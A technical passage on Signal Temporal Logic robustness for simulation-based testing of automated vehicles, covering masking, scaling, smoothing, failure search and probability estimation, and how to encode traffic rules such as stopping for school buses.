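The value −0.2 is correct as a distance to the opposite verdict, because the rule would not yet have applied if B had been slightly more than 0.2 m further out at second 4. But a developer who wants to know how badly the ego vehicle handled the cut-in learns only that B was 20 cm inside the threshold.

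Robustness also depends on how "until" is defined. For "the gap stays at least 10 m until B is in the lane", the definition in the table gives a robustness of 0.2. *ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) requires the first condition to still hold when the second begins, which gives −0.7.

### Masking

A minimum or maximum returns only one of its inputs, so one part of a formula can hide changes in another. In falsification, this is called masking. Suppose the gaps from second 4 to second 7 were 3, 2, 1 and 1 m instead of 9, 7, 6 and 8 m. The ego vehicle would come within 1 m of B, but the robustness of the gap-recovery rule would still be −0.2. No drive can score below −0.5 on this rule, because B's distance from the lane centre can't be negative.

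This is a problem for any search that uses robustness to choose its next simulation. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) calls a formula sensitive if a change in the robustness of any predicate changes the robustness of the whole formula. The standard definition of robustness doesn't have this property, so a search can make a drive more dangerous without changing its score.

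Masking also makes the score depend on how the rule is written. Suppose the gap must be at least 10 m if B is within 0.5 m of the lane centre and at least 5 m otherwise. When B's offset is 0.3 m and the gap is 15 m, the rule is clearly satisfied. Its robustness is 5 if it is written as two conditionals joined by "and", but 0.2 if it is written as "(B is in the lane and the gap is at least 10 m) or (B is not in the lane and the gap is at least 5 m)". Eddeland and colleagues ran into this problem when they translated engineers' block diagrams into STL, because a switch in a diagram can be translated either way.

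They also found that a translation can lose the margin altogether. A formula that refers only to a diagram's final true-or-false output gives the right verdict, but its robustness can take only two values.

### Mixed units and scaling

The target formula for the same drive requires B to start at least 3 m off the lane centre, enter the lane and then brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder. B's starting offset exceeds the threshold by 0.5 m, B ends up 0.5 m inside the lane threshold, and its braking exceeds the requirement by 0.5 m/s². The formula's robustness is therefore 0.5, with no clear unit. If the engineer measures braking in multiples of gravity instead, the last margin becomes 0.05, and so does the robustness of the whole formula, even though the drive and the verdict haven't changed.

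One requirement in Eddeland and colleagues keeps an engine below 5,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and, in higher gears, a car below 200 km/h. At 4,900 rpm and 120 km/h, the margins are 100 and 80. The minimum is therefore the speed margin, although the car is 40% below its limit and the engine is only 2% below its limit.

The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical size for that quantity. Dividing by a positive number preserves the sign, so no verdict changes, but it can change which part of the formula determines the score. If the engineer divides the margins in the gap-recovery rule by their own thresholds, 0.5 m and 10 m, the offset contributes −0.4 and the gap −0.1. The score is the larger value, −0.1, so it now reflects the gap. If the engineer instead divides the offset by a lane width of 3.5 m, which is just as reasonable, the offset contributes −0.06 and determines the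 score again.

Scaling makes numbers comparable if someone can justify the scales, but it does not remove masking, because the formula still returns only one of its inputs.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A conditional rule is vacuously satisfied if its condition never arises, as in the earlier case where B never leaves its own lane. If B stays 3.5 m from the centre of the ego lane and 4 m ahead, the gap-recovery rule has a robustness of 3.0. If B instead cuts in as before and the ego vehicle restores the gap to 10.5 m in time, the rule's robustness is only 0.5. Ranking drives by robustness would therefore place the first drive above the second, even though only the second tests whether the ego vehicle can restore the gap.

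*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) uses a rule of this kind, under which the ego vehicle must not collide with anything while it is moving. A stationary ego vehicle satisfies the rule even if another car drives into it. The tester may want this, but a driving system that never sets off would also pass.

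A recording that ends early can have a similar effect. In Alcan's definition, an "always" whose interval contains no samples has a robustness of plus infinity. If an "always" rule covers seconds 5 to 8 and the simulator stops at second 4 because the cars have collided, the drive gets the best possible score on that rule.

Eddeland and colleagues propose multiplying the robustness of the "if" half by a constant, to steer a search toward making that half true before violating the "then" half. With a factor of 10, the score of the drive in which B stays in its lane rises from 3 to 30. A search for low scores will avoid such drives, but the higher scores will further mislead a person who reads them as good performance.

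Checking the condition separately is safer when reporting results. "B comes within 0.5 m of the centre at some time from second 0 to second 4" has a robustness of 0.2 in the original drive and −3.0 in the drive where B stays in its lane. A tester can then record the second drive as "not tested" instead of "passed".

### Additive and averaged scores

Valued Booleans are an attempt to deal with masking. Each formula gets a true-or-false value and, separately, a non-negative number for the margin. In the additive version that Eddeland and colleagues test, "and" combines margins $x$ and $y$ as follows:

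- If both parts are true, the result is true with margin $1/(1/x + 1/y)$.
- If one part is false, the result is false with that part's margin.
- If both are false, the result is false with margin $x + y$.

"Or" works the same way with true and false exchanged. "Always" and "eventually" apply these rules across all samples, with an adjustment for the time between samples. The adjustment has no effect at one sample per second. Because the truth value is separate from the margin, the choice of margin can't change the verdict.

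In the gap-recovery rule, the gaps at seconds 4 to 7 fall short by 1, 3, 4 and 2 m. "Eventually" combines these shortfalls into a margin of 0.48, and combining that with the 0.2 m from B's offset gives "false, 0.14". With much smaller gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 1 m, the result is "false, 0.18". The score now changes with the gap, but only slightly, because the smallest number still has the most effect. Multiplying the "if" half by 10 makes the difference much larger, with the two drives scoring 0.39 and 1.01.

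The disadvantage is that the margin is no longer a distance. The no-contact rule now scores 1.11 on a drive whose smallest gap is 6 m. If the gap at second 7 had been 6 m instead of 8 m, the score would fall to 1.06, correctly reflecting a second close moment, whereas the minimum would not change. But the score also falls as the drive gets longer. An ego vehicle that stays 20 m behind another car scores 2.22 over 9 samples and 0.22 over 90, so a long, uneventful drive scores lower than the cut-in. Writing the same condition twice also halves its margin when the condition is true. Additive scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing drives of equal length under one formula.

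Eddeland and colleagues compared the additive and standard versions in searches for violations. On a model of an automatic transmission, the additive version did clearly better on four of eight formulas. One of these required a particular gear in each of five time windows, so information about every window helped. The standard version did clearly better on two others and on both formulas for a fuel-control model. For some formulas, a score that showed only whether the formula held worked as well as one of the two versions. Additive scoring is worth trying when a formula has many parts, but it won't necessarily do better.

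Averaging over time is another option. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) notes that robustness can depend heavily on a single point in a signal and proposes a weighted sum over the interval instead. Unlike a valued Boolean, an average alone does not preserve the verdict. The average gap in the cut-in drive is 11.4 m. If the cars had overlapped by 1 m at second 6, the average would still have been 10.7 m, so a drive with a collision would have received a score well above zero.

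### Smooth approximations

Some searches and planners use gradients, which show how the score would change if each input changed slightly. With exact minimums and maximums, the gradient is usually zero for every sample except the one that determines the score. STLCG, the tool in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, can replace them with smooth functions. Its successor, which Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, present, computes all starting times in parallel. (The "masking" in their title refers to masks on arrays of numbers, not to one predicate hiding another.)

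A common choice is the log-sum-exp function:

$$\widetilde{\max}(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{k a_i}, \qquad \widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_n) = -\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k a_i}$$

A larger $k$ gives a closer approximation. The smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, because the sum includes the largest term and adds positive terms to it. It exceeds the true maximum by at most $\log(n)/k$. The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum.

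Either error can reverse a verdict. If several numbers are slightly positive, their smooth minimum can be negative, so "always" or "and" can appear false when every part is true. If several numbers are slightly negative, their smooth maximum can be positive, so "eventually" or "or" can appear true when every option is false. To rule out false passes, Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, keep the smooth minimum but replace the maximum with a weighted average:

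$$\widetilde{\max}(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \frac{\sum_i a_i e^{k a_i}}{\sum_i e^{k a_i}}$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. Any formula can be rewritten so that "not" applies only to individual predicates. Every step then gives a value no higher than the exact one, so the final score is a lower bound on the exact robustness. If the score is positive, so is the exact robustness, and the trace satisfies the formula.

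The table applies both methods to the cut-in drive, with the original 3-second deadline and with the 4-second deadline that the drive meets.

| Method | 3-second deadline (violated) | 4-second deadline (satisfied) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Log-sum-exp, $k = 1$ | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| Lower bound of Gilpin and colleagues, $k = 1$ | −0.61 | 0.04 |
| Either method, $k = 10$ | −0.20 | 1.00 |

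At $k = 1$, log-sum-exp gives a positive value for a drive that violates the formula. The weighted average, which is a lower bound, has the correct sign for both drives, but its value for the second is barely above zero. It can also be negative when the formula is true. *TLINet* (2024) gives an example in which "eventually" has an exact robustness of 0.1, while the weighted average with $k = 1$ is about −0.25. The paper proposes a "sparse" softmax instead, which keeps the correct sign under a condition on its parameters.

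Smoothing reduces masking only when the approximation is rough. At second 4, log-sum-exp with $k = 1$ gives the four gaps together 41% of the influence on the conditional's score. With $k = 10$, their share falls to about 0.03%, so they are masked again. Kapoor and colleagues describe a common compromise in deep learning, where $k$ starts small and increases during optimisation.

A planner can use a lower bound on robustness, because a positive value proves that the planned drive satisfies the formula. A tester looking for failures needs an upper bound, because a negative value then proves a violation. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls these two guarantees soundness and reverse-soundness, and shows that the standard log-sum-exp version of robustness has neither at a finite $k$. A tester can get an upper bound by computing the lower bound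 for the negated formula and changing its sign.

An even simpler approach is to use the smooth score to guide the search and exact robustness to decide whether a drive violates the formula. Exact robustness is now quick to compute. Across nine formulas and traces of 512 samples, Alcan's method was on average 243 times as fast as STLCG++ on an ordinary processor.

### Margin and harm

Robustness measures the distance to a different verdict, not how much harm a violation would cause, even when it is exact, the scales are well chosen and there is no masking. An ego vehicle that stops 2 m behind another car in a queue has the same no-contact margin as one that comes within 2 m of another car at 110 km/h. If the simulator ends a drive at first contact, the final clearance is zero whether the cars touch at 5 km/h or 80 km/h.

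The gap-recovery rule can even rank drives in the wrong order. If B is exactly in the lane centre at second 4 and the gap stays at 9.4 m until the deadline, the robustness is −0.5. The drive in which the gap shrinks to 1 m scores −0.2, closer to passing, because B is 0.3 m off the centre at second 4.

Tuncali and colleagues want scores near zero to indicate collisions at very low speed, and strongly negative scores to indicate collisions at high speed. They write that the score "can be designed" this way, so the tester has to build in the connection with speed. Lindemann and colleagues suggest applying a cost function to robustness to reflect the severity of events with low margins. Their function always assigns a higher cost to lower robustness, so it can give small margins more weight, but it can't distinguish two drives with the same robustness or correct a wrong ranking. Doing either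 requires more information, such as impact speed or the type of road user involved. The benchmark *ScenicRules*, for example, defines separate violation scores for its rules.

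## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers can use the scores from simulated drives to decide what to simulate next. Their goal may be to find one violation, collect many violations in realistic proportions, or estimate how often violations occur. The last two goals also require a model of how likely each disturbance is, for example the chance that an oncoming driver suddenly accelerates or that a sensor reports a car 2 m from its true position.

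Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the series of disturbances in a drive, $p(\mathbf{x})$ its probability and $f(\mathbf{x})$ the resulting trace.

| Goal | Mathematical form | What the formula must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Find one violation | any $\mathbf{x}$ for which $f(\mathbf{x})$ violates $\varphi$ | a correct verdict, and preferably a score to guide the search |
| Sample violations | draw $\mathbf{x}$ in proportion to $p(\mathbf{x})$, but only from the series that lead to a violation | a correct verdict on every drive, and a score that separates near misses from safe drives |
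| Estimate the probability of a violation | $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ violates } \varphi\}]$ | a correct verdict on every drive and, for some methods, a score for unfinished drives |

Mistakes in the formula do more damage when the goal is to estimate how often failures occur. When a search returns one drive, an engineer can watch it and discard it if the formula was wrong. An estimate combines thousands of verdicts that nobody checks, so a wrong threshold can change the result without anyone noticing.

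### Finding one violation

In falsification, a program repeatedly chooses the inputs for a drive, simulates the drive and computes its robustness, using each result to choose the next inputs. It stops when the robustness falls below zero or the simulation budget runs out. Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011) are established tools for this, and Tuncali and colleagues built their driving tests as an add-on to S-TaLiRo.

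An input such as throttle position can change at every instant, so the tools search over a few values and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven throttle values and three brake values define each drive. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.2, so the search has found a violation.

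The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next inputs. Simulated annealing, which Corso and colleagues describe, makes a random change to the current inputs and keeps it if the score falls. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta}$, so a larger $\beta$ makes keeping it less likely. Keeping some of these changes lets the search leave a region where every small change raises the score but no drive violates the formula.

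Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replace the numerical optimiser with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The prompt contains the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of up to ten earlier simulations. Because the inputs are named, the model can use general knowledge about them, for example by trying full throttle first. On six of 21 benchmark specifications, it always found a violation in the first simulation. It ranked first or joint first on 14 of the 21, but on four others it found no violation within its limit of 100 simulations, while the competing tools could use up to 1,500.

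A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe. Tuncali and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine in general whether a drive that violates the specification exists.

### Likely failures, and formulas that describe their causes

A falsifier may return a drive in which another driver behaves too strangely to be realistic. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure. Usually, a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance at each time step. It receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward, and a large penalty if the drive ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole series of disturbances, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

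Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a suitable probability model for a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. At each 0.18-second step, the oncoming car has a 1 in 100 chance of moderate extra acceleration, a 1 in 100 chance of moderate extra braking, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching its turn signal. A collision that needs one signal switch is therefore about ten times as likely as one that needs two moderate speed changes.

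In adaptive stress testing as Corso and colleagues define it, a failure is entry into a fixed set of states, which is single-region reachability. To use this method to find missed deadlines, a tester would have to add a monitor's memory and clock to the state.

Corso and Kochenderfer also use a simple failure, a collision between the ego vehicle and the other road user. They use STL to describe the *disturbances* that lead to the collision. Their program starts with 1,000 random formulas. For each one, it samples disturbance series that satisfy the formula, simulates them and scores the formula better if the drives end in likely collisions. It then keeps good formulas, combines parts of different ones and makes random changes, for 30 generations.

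For one starting position, the best formula described the oncoming car accelerating hard in the first two time steps. The ego vehicle had estimated that it had time to turn, and 96.8% of the drives that satisfied the formula ended in a collision. When the program chose all seven possible disturbances equally often, only 0.8% of drives ended in a collision. For another starting position, the formula described the oncoming car switching on its turn signal but continuing straight ahead, and 99.4% of those drives ended in a collision. A developer can act on this result because it shows that the ego vehicle relies too much on turn signals.

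These percentages don't count the simulations needed to find the formula. The formulas also vary in how well they explain collisions. From a third starting position, only 16.4% of the drives that satisfied the best formula ended in a collision, so the formula omits much of what determines whether a collision happens. In a test with a pedestrian, every drive that satisfied the formula ended in a collision, but the formula fixed the pedestrian's acceleration to exact values at every step, which makes it closer to a recording of one drive than to an explanation.

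### Estimating a probability by splitting

The simplest way to estimate a probability is the Monte Carlo method, which simulates many random drives and counts the violations. If 1 drive in 10,000 violates the formula, a sample of 100 drives will probably contain no violations. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about a million drives.

Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution $q$, in which dangerous ones occur more often, and corrects for this by weighting each violation by $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$. This works well if $q$ resembles the true distribution of failures, but otherwise a few drives with enormous weights can dominate the estimate.

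Adaptive multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in small steps. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) combine it with STL robustness in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*.

1. Simulate 250 drives. After every time step, compute each drive's robustness from the part simulated so far.
2. Set a threshold that separates the 25 drives with the highest final robustness from the rest, and discard those 25.
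3. Replace each discarded drive with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor's robustness first fell below the threshold. Simulate the rest again with new random disturbances.
4. Set a new threshold in the same way and repeat until it reaches zero, the boundary of a violation.

Each round keeps 225 of the 250 drives, or 90%. After $M$ rounds, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = 0.9^{M} \times \text{the share of the final 250 drives that violate the formula.}$$

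If it takes 50 rounds and every final drive violates the specification, the estimate is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The monitor stores its intermediate results, so it can update the robustness after each time step without re-evaluating the whole drive.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested the method on a 4-second lane change. The ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 25 m ahead. One slower car cuts into the lane the ego vehicle needs for overtaking, and another merges from the right. The other cars move the same way in every drive, and only the ego vehicle's perception errors vary. A statistical model trained on 65,500 real lidar records determines when the ego vehicle fails to detect an object and how far it misplaces the objects it does detect.

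The four formulas come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The table gives the estimated number of violations per 100,000 drives. The reference values come from a separate Monte Carlo run of 100,000 drives.

| Rule | Reference | Monte Carlo, 250 drives | Importance sampling, fixed $q$ | Importance sampling, learned $q$ | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance, with extra time after a cut-in | 910 | 1,200 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 880 |
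| Do not brake unnecessarily | 200 | 0 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | 150 |
| Do not obstruct traffic by driving slowly | 360 | 0 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 470 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Importance sampling failed badly. The fixed distribution made the ego vehicle miss half of all objects, which is so unrealistic that most violations received almost no weight. The learned distribution produced more violations of the third rule as training continued, but the estimated probability of violating that rule fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the distribution had learned to produce a small set of unlikely failures.

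Splitting's estimates came close for the first three rules, but some of its advantage over Monte Carlo comes from simulating more drives. Splitting starts with 250 drives, and each round adds 25 partly new ones. Reaching a probability of 200 in 100,000 takes about 59 rounds, which adds nearly 1,500 partial drives. A Monte Carlo run with 1,700 drives would contain three or four violations of the braking rule on average. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their method's varying number of simulations makes efficiency hard to compare.

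For the rarest rule, the splitting estimate is about seven times the reference. The reference is also uncertain, because it rests on only about five violations, but not by a factor of seven. This rule also caused many "extinctions", where all the remaining drives have the same robustness, so the algorithm has no lower-scoring drives to copy. Extinctions became too frequent when the algorithm discarded too few or too many drives.

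### Sampling failures with diffusion models

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to generate many different failures, because a probability doesn't describe what the failures look like and a search for only the most likely failure may miss others. Diffusion models, which also power image generators, start with random noise and turn it into realistic data in small steps.

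The training data are series of disturbances, each labelled with the robustness of the drive it produced. The model learns to generate a series for a given robustness. In each round, the program uses the model to generate series for robustness values between the current threshold and the failure level, simulates them and records the robustness they reach. It then lowers the threshold, usually to the median of the new scores, and trains the model on the drives with low robustness. The rounds continue until the threshold reaches the failure level.

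Every failure in these experiments amounts to reaching a single region. A pendulum fails if it tilts by more than 30 degrees, and a simulated lunar lander fails if it touches down outside its pad. In the driving experiment, the ego vehicle crosses an intersection with errors in its measurements of another car's position and speed. A drive fails if the cars come within 0.06 units of each other. About 1 in 5,000 of the 6 million Monte Carlo drives failed.

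In the lander experiment, 91% of the runs that adaptive stress testing generated after training were failures, compared with 67% of those from the diffusion model. But the failures from adaptive stress testing resembled only 3% of the reference failures that Monte Carlo had found, while those from the diffusion model resembled 88%. A developer who fixed only the failure that adaptive stress testing repeatedly found would have missed most of the others.

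*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) also studies two cars at an intersection, but uses a stricter definition of failure, in which the smallest distance between the cars must be zero. A lane is 0.04 wide in the paper's units. The 2024 experiment counted any approach within 0.06 as a failure. If it used the same scale, that is one and a half lane widths. The failure rates of the two studies are therefore not comparable.

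Wang and colleagues first trained one model for all four directions from which the other car could approach. Failures with a car from the north were much more common and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed failures with cars from the other directions. Wang and colleagues then trained a separate model for each direction. Collisions made up 21% of the generated drives with a car from the south, compared with 0.5% with a car from the north.

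To make the models fast enough to use while driving, their 1,000 generation steps were compressed into one, which cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. For cars from the north, however, the samples then resembled only 20% of the reference failures, down from 90%. A planner that used the fast models to avoid likely collisions had 11 collisions in 130,000 drives, compared with 29 for the original controller. Both failed to reach their destination in time in more than 85% of drives.

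The base failure rate in this study is unclear. About 800 million Monte Carlo drives with the original controller produced 5,020 failures, or roughly 6 per million. But the 29 collisions in 130,000 drives with a controller of the same configuration amount to 223 per million. The paper does not explain the difference.

### What changes when the formula grows

Longer formulas are not always harder to falsify. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report results for ten formulas on the same model of a car with an automatic transmission. The table gives the average number of simulations in the runs that found a violation, out of ten runs per formula.

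| Formula | Random sampling | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit for 20 seconds | no violation found | 1.0 |
| Engine speed limit | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Gear-change rule, first gear | 923 (1 run of 10) | no violation found |
| Gear-change rule, second gear | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Gear-change rule, third gear | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| Gear-change rule, fourth gear | 932 (3 runs of 10) | no violation found |
| Three speed limits that depend on engine speed, tested separately | 74.4, 251.3 and 185.2 | 3.3, 4.7 and 4.8 |
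| The same three joined by "and" | 58.8 | 3.1 |

The gear-change rules differ only in the gear, yet random sampling needed over 200 times as many simulations for some as for others. The plain speed limit is one of the simplest formulas, but random sampling never found a violation, because violating it requires nearly full throttle for 20 seconds. Joining three rules with "and" made a violation easier to find, since breaking any one of them is enough.

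Deadlines cause a different problem, which affects splitting. Step 3 of the algorithm relies on a drive's robustness staying below the threshold once it has fallen below it. This holds for the four lane-change rules because each is an "always" over conditions about the present and the past, so its robustness is the lowest value so far, which can never rise.

It is not true of the gap-recovery rule, under which the gap must reach 10 m within 3 seconds of any moment when car B is in the ego lane. When B arrives at second 4 with a gap of 9 m, the robustness so far falls to −0.2. If the gap then reaches 10.5 m at second 7, the robustness rises to 0.5. A copy that starts at second 4 can therefore end above the threshold, although the calculation assumes that it stays below. A tester can avoid this by writing the rule with past operators:

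$$G_{[3,7]}\,\neg\bigl(O_{[3,3]}(d \leq 0.5) \wedge H_{[0,3]}(g < 10)\bigr)$$

This forbids any moment at which B was in the lane exactly 3 seconds earlier and the gap has been below 10 m ever since. The verdict is the same, but the score now changes only when a deadline passes. The last deadline passes at second 7, which is too late for a copy to turn out differently.

Longer formulas also make it harder to tell why a drive failed. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2022), in *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems*, study systems with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. Their method also multiplies the probabilities of successive thresholds, but it generates new drives differently. It combines an existing drive $\mathbf{x}_e$ that meets the current threshold with a random drive $\mathbf{x}_f$:

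$$\mathbf{x}(\theta) = \mathbf{x}_e \cos\theta + \mathbf{x}_f \sin\theta$$

As $\theta$ varies, these drives form an ellipse. Robustness can cross the threshold only at points where one of the predicates crosses it at some time step, and a short equation gives those points exactly. The program then picks a random drive from the parts of the ellipse that meet the threshold, so it never rejects one. The number of points to check grows linearly with the number of predicates and time steps, so a longer formula adds little computation per sample.

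In one test, a robot must avoid two obstacles and, whenever it enters one goal area, reach another within 0.25 seconds. A single run of the method estimated the failure probability at 0.027%. Scher and colleagues also ran 100 Monte Carlo trials of 10,000 drives each, and 60% of the trials contained no failure. If the true probability were 0.027%, only about 7% of the trials should have contained no failure. The Monte Carlo result suggests a probability closer to 0.005%, so the single estimate may be several times too high.

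The robot can fail by hitting an obstacle or by reaching the second goal too late. The robustness of the whole formula doesn't show which happened, so Scher and colleagues had to check the sampled failures against each part of the formula. Collisions were about four times as common as late arrivals on average, but in some batches of 1,000 failures late arrivals outnumbered collisions. The researchers suggest splitting up the specification to study rare causes, because a sample may otherwise contain few or no failures from those causes.

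They did this for another simulated robot, which had to reach a goal without hitting a tree. It failed to reach the goal on time in 16% of drives, while the estimated chance of a collision was below 6 in 100 million. A single estimate for the whole formula would also have been 16%, but it would not have shown that collisions contributed almost nothing. The collision figure is much less certain than the 16% because it depends on a normal distribution fitted to a limited number of simulations.

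Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' program outputs a "critical time", the moment that determines the robustness. For a speed limit, this is when the car is fastest. For the gap-recovery rule in the drive where B cuts in and brakes, it is second 4, when B arrives in the lane, so the same masking affects both the critical time and the score.

A tester who already suspects a cause can write it into the formula. One requirement from Tuncali and colleagues forbids a collision shortly after a period in which a sensor failed to detect a visible object or badly misjudged its position. A search for violations is then a search for collisions that follow perception errors. When it finds one, the developer knows which sensor and which few seconds to examine, although the order of events doesn't prove that the error caused the collision.

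## Traffic rules with conditions, deadlines and exceptions

Most of the failures that these searches look for violate the rule "never touch another road user". This rule is both too strict and too lenient as a standard for the ego vehicle.

The no-contact formula is too strict because it is also violated by collisions that another driver causes. If the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light and another driver runs into the back of it, the formula is false and the test fails, although the ego vehicle did nothing wrong. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, give the example of a human driver who loses control and hits an automated car. Applying the rule only while the ego vehicle is moving, as Tuncali and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because another driver can also hit a moving car from behind.

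The no-contact formula is too lenient because dangerous driving often ends without contact. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, lists no collisions, so all those drives satisfy the formula. Good Morning America quotes Vishay Nihalani, a product director at Waymo, as saying about the incidents that "just operating safely isn't enough".

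A better rule has to state what the ego vehicle must do and when.

### Trigger, response and exception

Many traffic rules have the form "when $c$ arises, do $r$ within $T$ seconds, unless $e$":

$$G\bigl((c \wedge \neg e) \rightarrow F_{[0,T]}\, r\bigr)$$

For example, the gap-recovery rule for the drive where car B cuts in has no exception. In that rule, $c$ is the condition that B is near the lane centre, $r$ is a gap of 10 m and $T$ is 3 seconds.

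Other rules require the ego vehicle to keep doing something, such as staying stopped. "Until" is too strong for these, because $\psi\,U\,\varphi$ is false if $\varphi$ never comes true. A car that is still waiting behind a school bus when the recording ends would fail. Specifications therefore often use "weak until" instead, written here as $\psi\,W_I\,\varphi$. It is true if, at every instant in the interval $I$, either $\psi$ is true or $\varphi$ has already come true. Without an interval, it covers the rest of the trace.

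An exception can go in either half of the conditional. "If $c$ and not $e$, then $r$" has the same verdict and the same robustness as "if $c$, then $e$ or $r$". The choice affects how many drives a tester counts as having tested the rule. If the exception is in the "if" half, a drive in which it always applied satisfies the rule vacuously, but if it is in the "then" half, the same drive looks like a test that the ego vehicle passed.

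### A stopped school bus

Texas law requires a driver who approaches a school bus with its stop signals on to stop and remain stopped, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The requirement to remain stopped is the hard part.

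Three predicates are enough for a first attempt:

- $s$: a school bus within 50 m has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
- $b$: the ego vehicle has not yet reached the bus.
- $h$: the ego vehicle is standing still and has not yet reached the bus.

Let $\uparrow\! s$ mean that $s$ is true now but was false at the previous sample. This happens when the bus turns on its signals or when the ego vehicle comes within range of a bus that already has them on. The simplest rule, "stop within 5 seconds", is then $G(\uparrow\! s \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\,h)$.

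A car can satisfy that rule and still do what the law forbids. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The Waymo car came from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop arm.

The rule "once stopped, stay stopped until the signals end", or $G((h \wedge s) \rightarrow (h\,W\,\neg s))$, catches the Atlanta car. But it misses the earliest event in Waymo's recall report, from the same date, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded while the stop arm was still out. The rule applies only after a car has stopped, so it doesn't cover a car that proceeds without stopping.

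The signals therefore have to be the trigger, and the standstill has to last:

$$G\Bigl((\uparrow\! s \wedge k) \rightarrow \bigl(F_{[0,5]}(h\;W\;\neg s)\bigr) \wedge \bigl(b\;W\;\neg s\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The ego vehicle must stop within 5 seconds and stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals, and it must not reach the bus in the meantime. Without the last clause, a car could drive past the bus at second 2 and still comply if the signals ended at second 4.

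The exception comes from the predicate $k$, which is true only if the ego vehicle still has room to stop when the duty begins. At 8 m/s, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² travels 4 m before braking and 8 m while braking, so it needs 12 m to stop. If the lights come on when it is 5 m away, the rule doesn't apply.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a bus in the next lane. The bus turns on its signals at second 1 and keeps them on past the end of the recording.

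| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance to the bus (m) | 30 | 22 | 15.5 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The drive satisfies the no-contact rule. It also satisfies "stop within 5 seconds", because the car is stationary 3 seconds after the signals come on. It violates the full rule, because the car has room to stop at second 1 (it has 22 m and needs 12 m), but no stop it makes by second 6 lasts until the signals end. The violation is certain once the car restarts at second 7, 3 seconds before it passes the end of the bus.

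A single region would be enough to detect the car passing the bus. If the joint state includes the bus's signals, "alongside a bus with its signals on" is a set of joint states, and the car enters it by second 10. This much shorter formula is reasonable for a tester who cares only about whether the car passes the bus. But it misses a car that creeps towards the children and stops again just short of the bus, and it counts a car as violating the rule if it was already alongside when the lights came on.

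### How an exception undid the rule

Waymo's explanation of the fault shows why exceptions matter. Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

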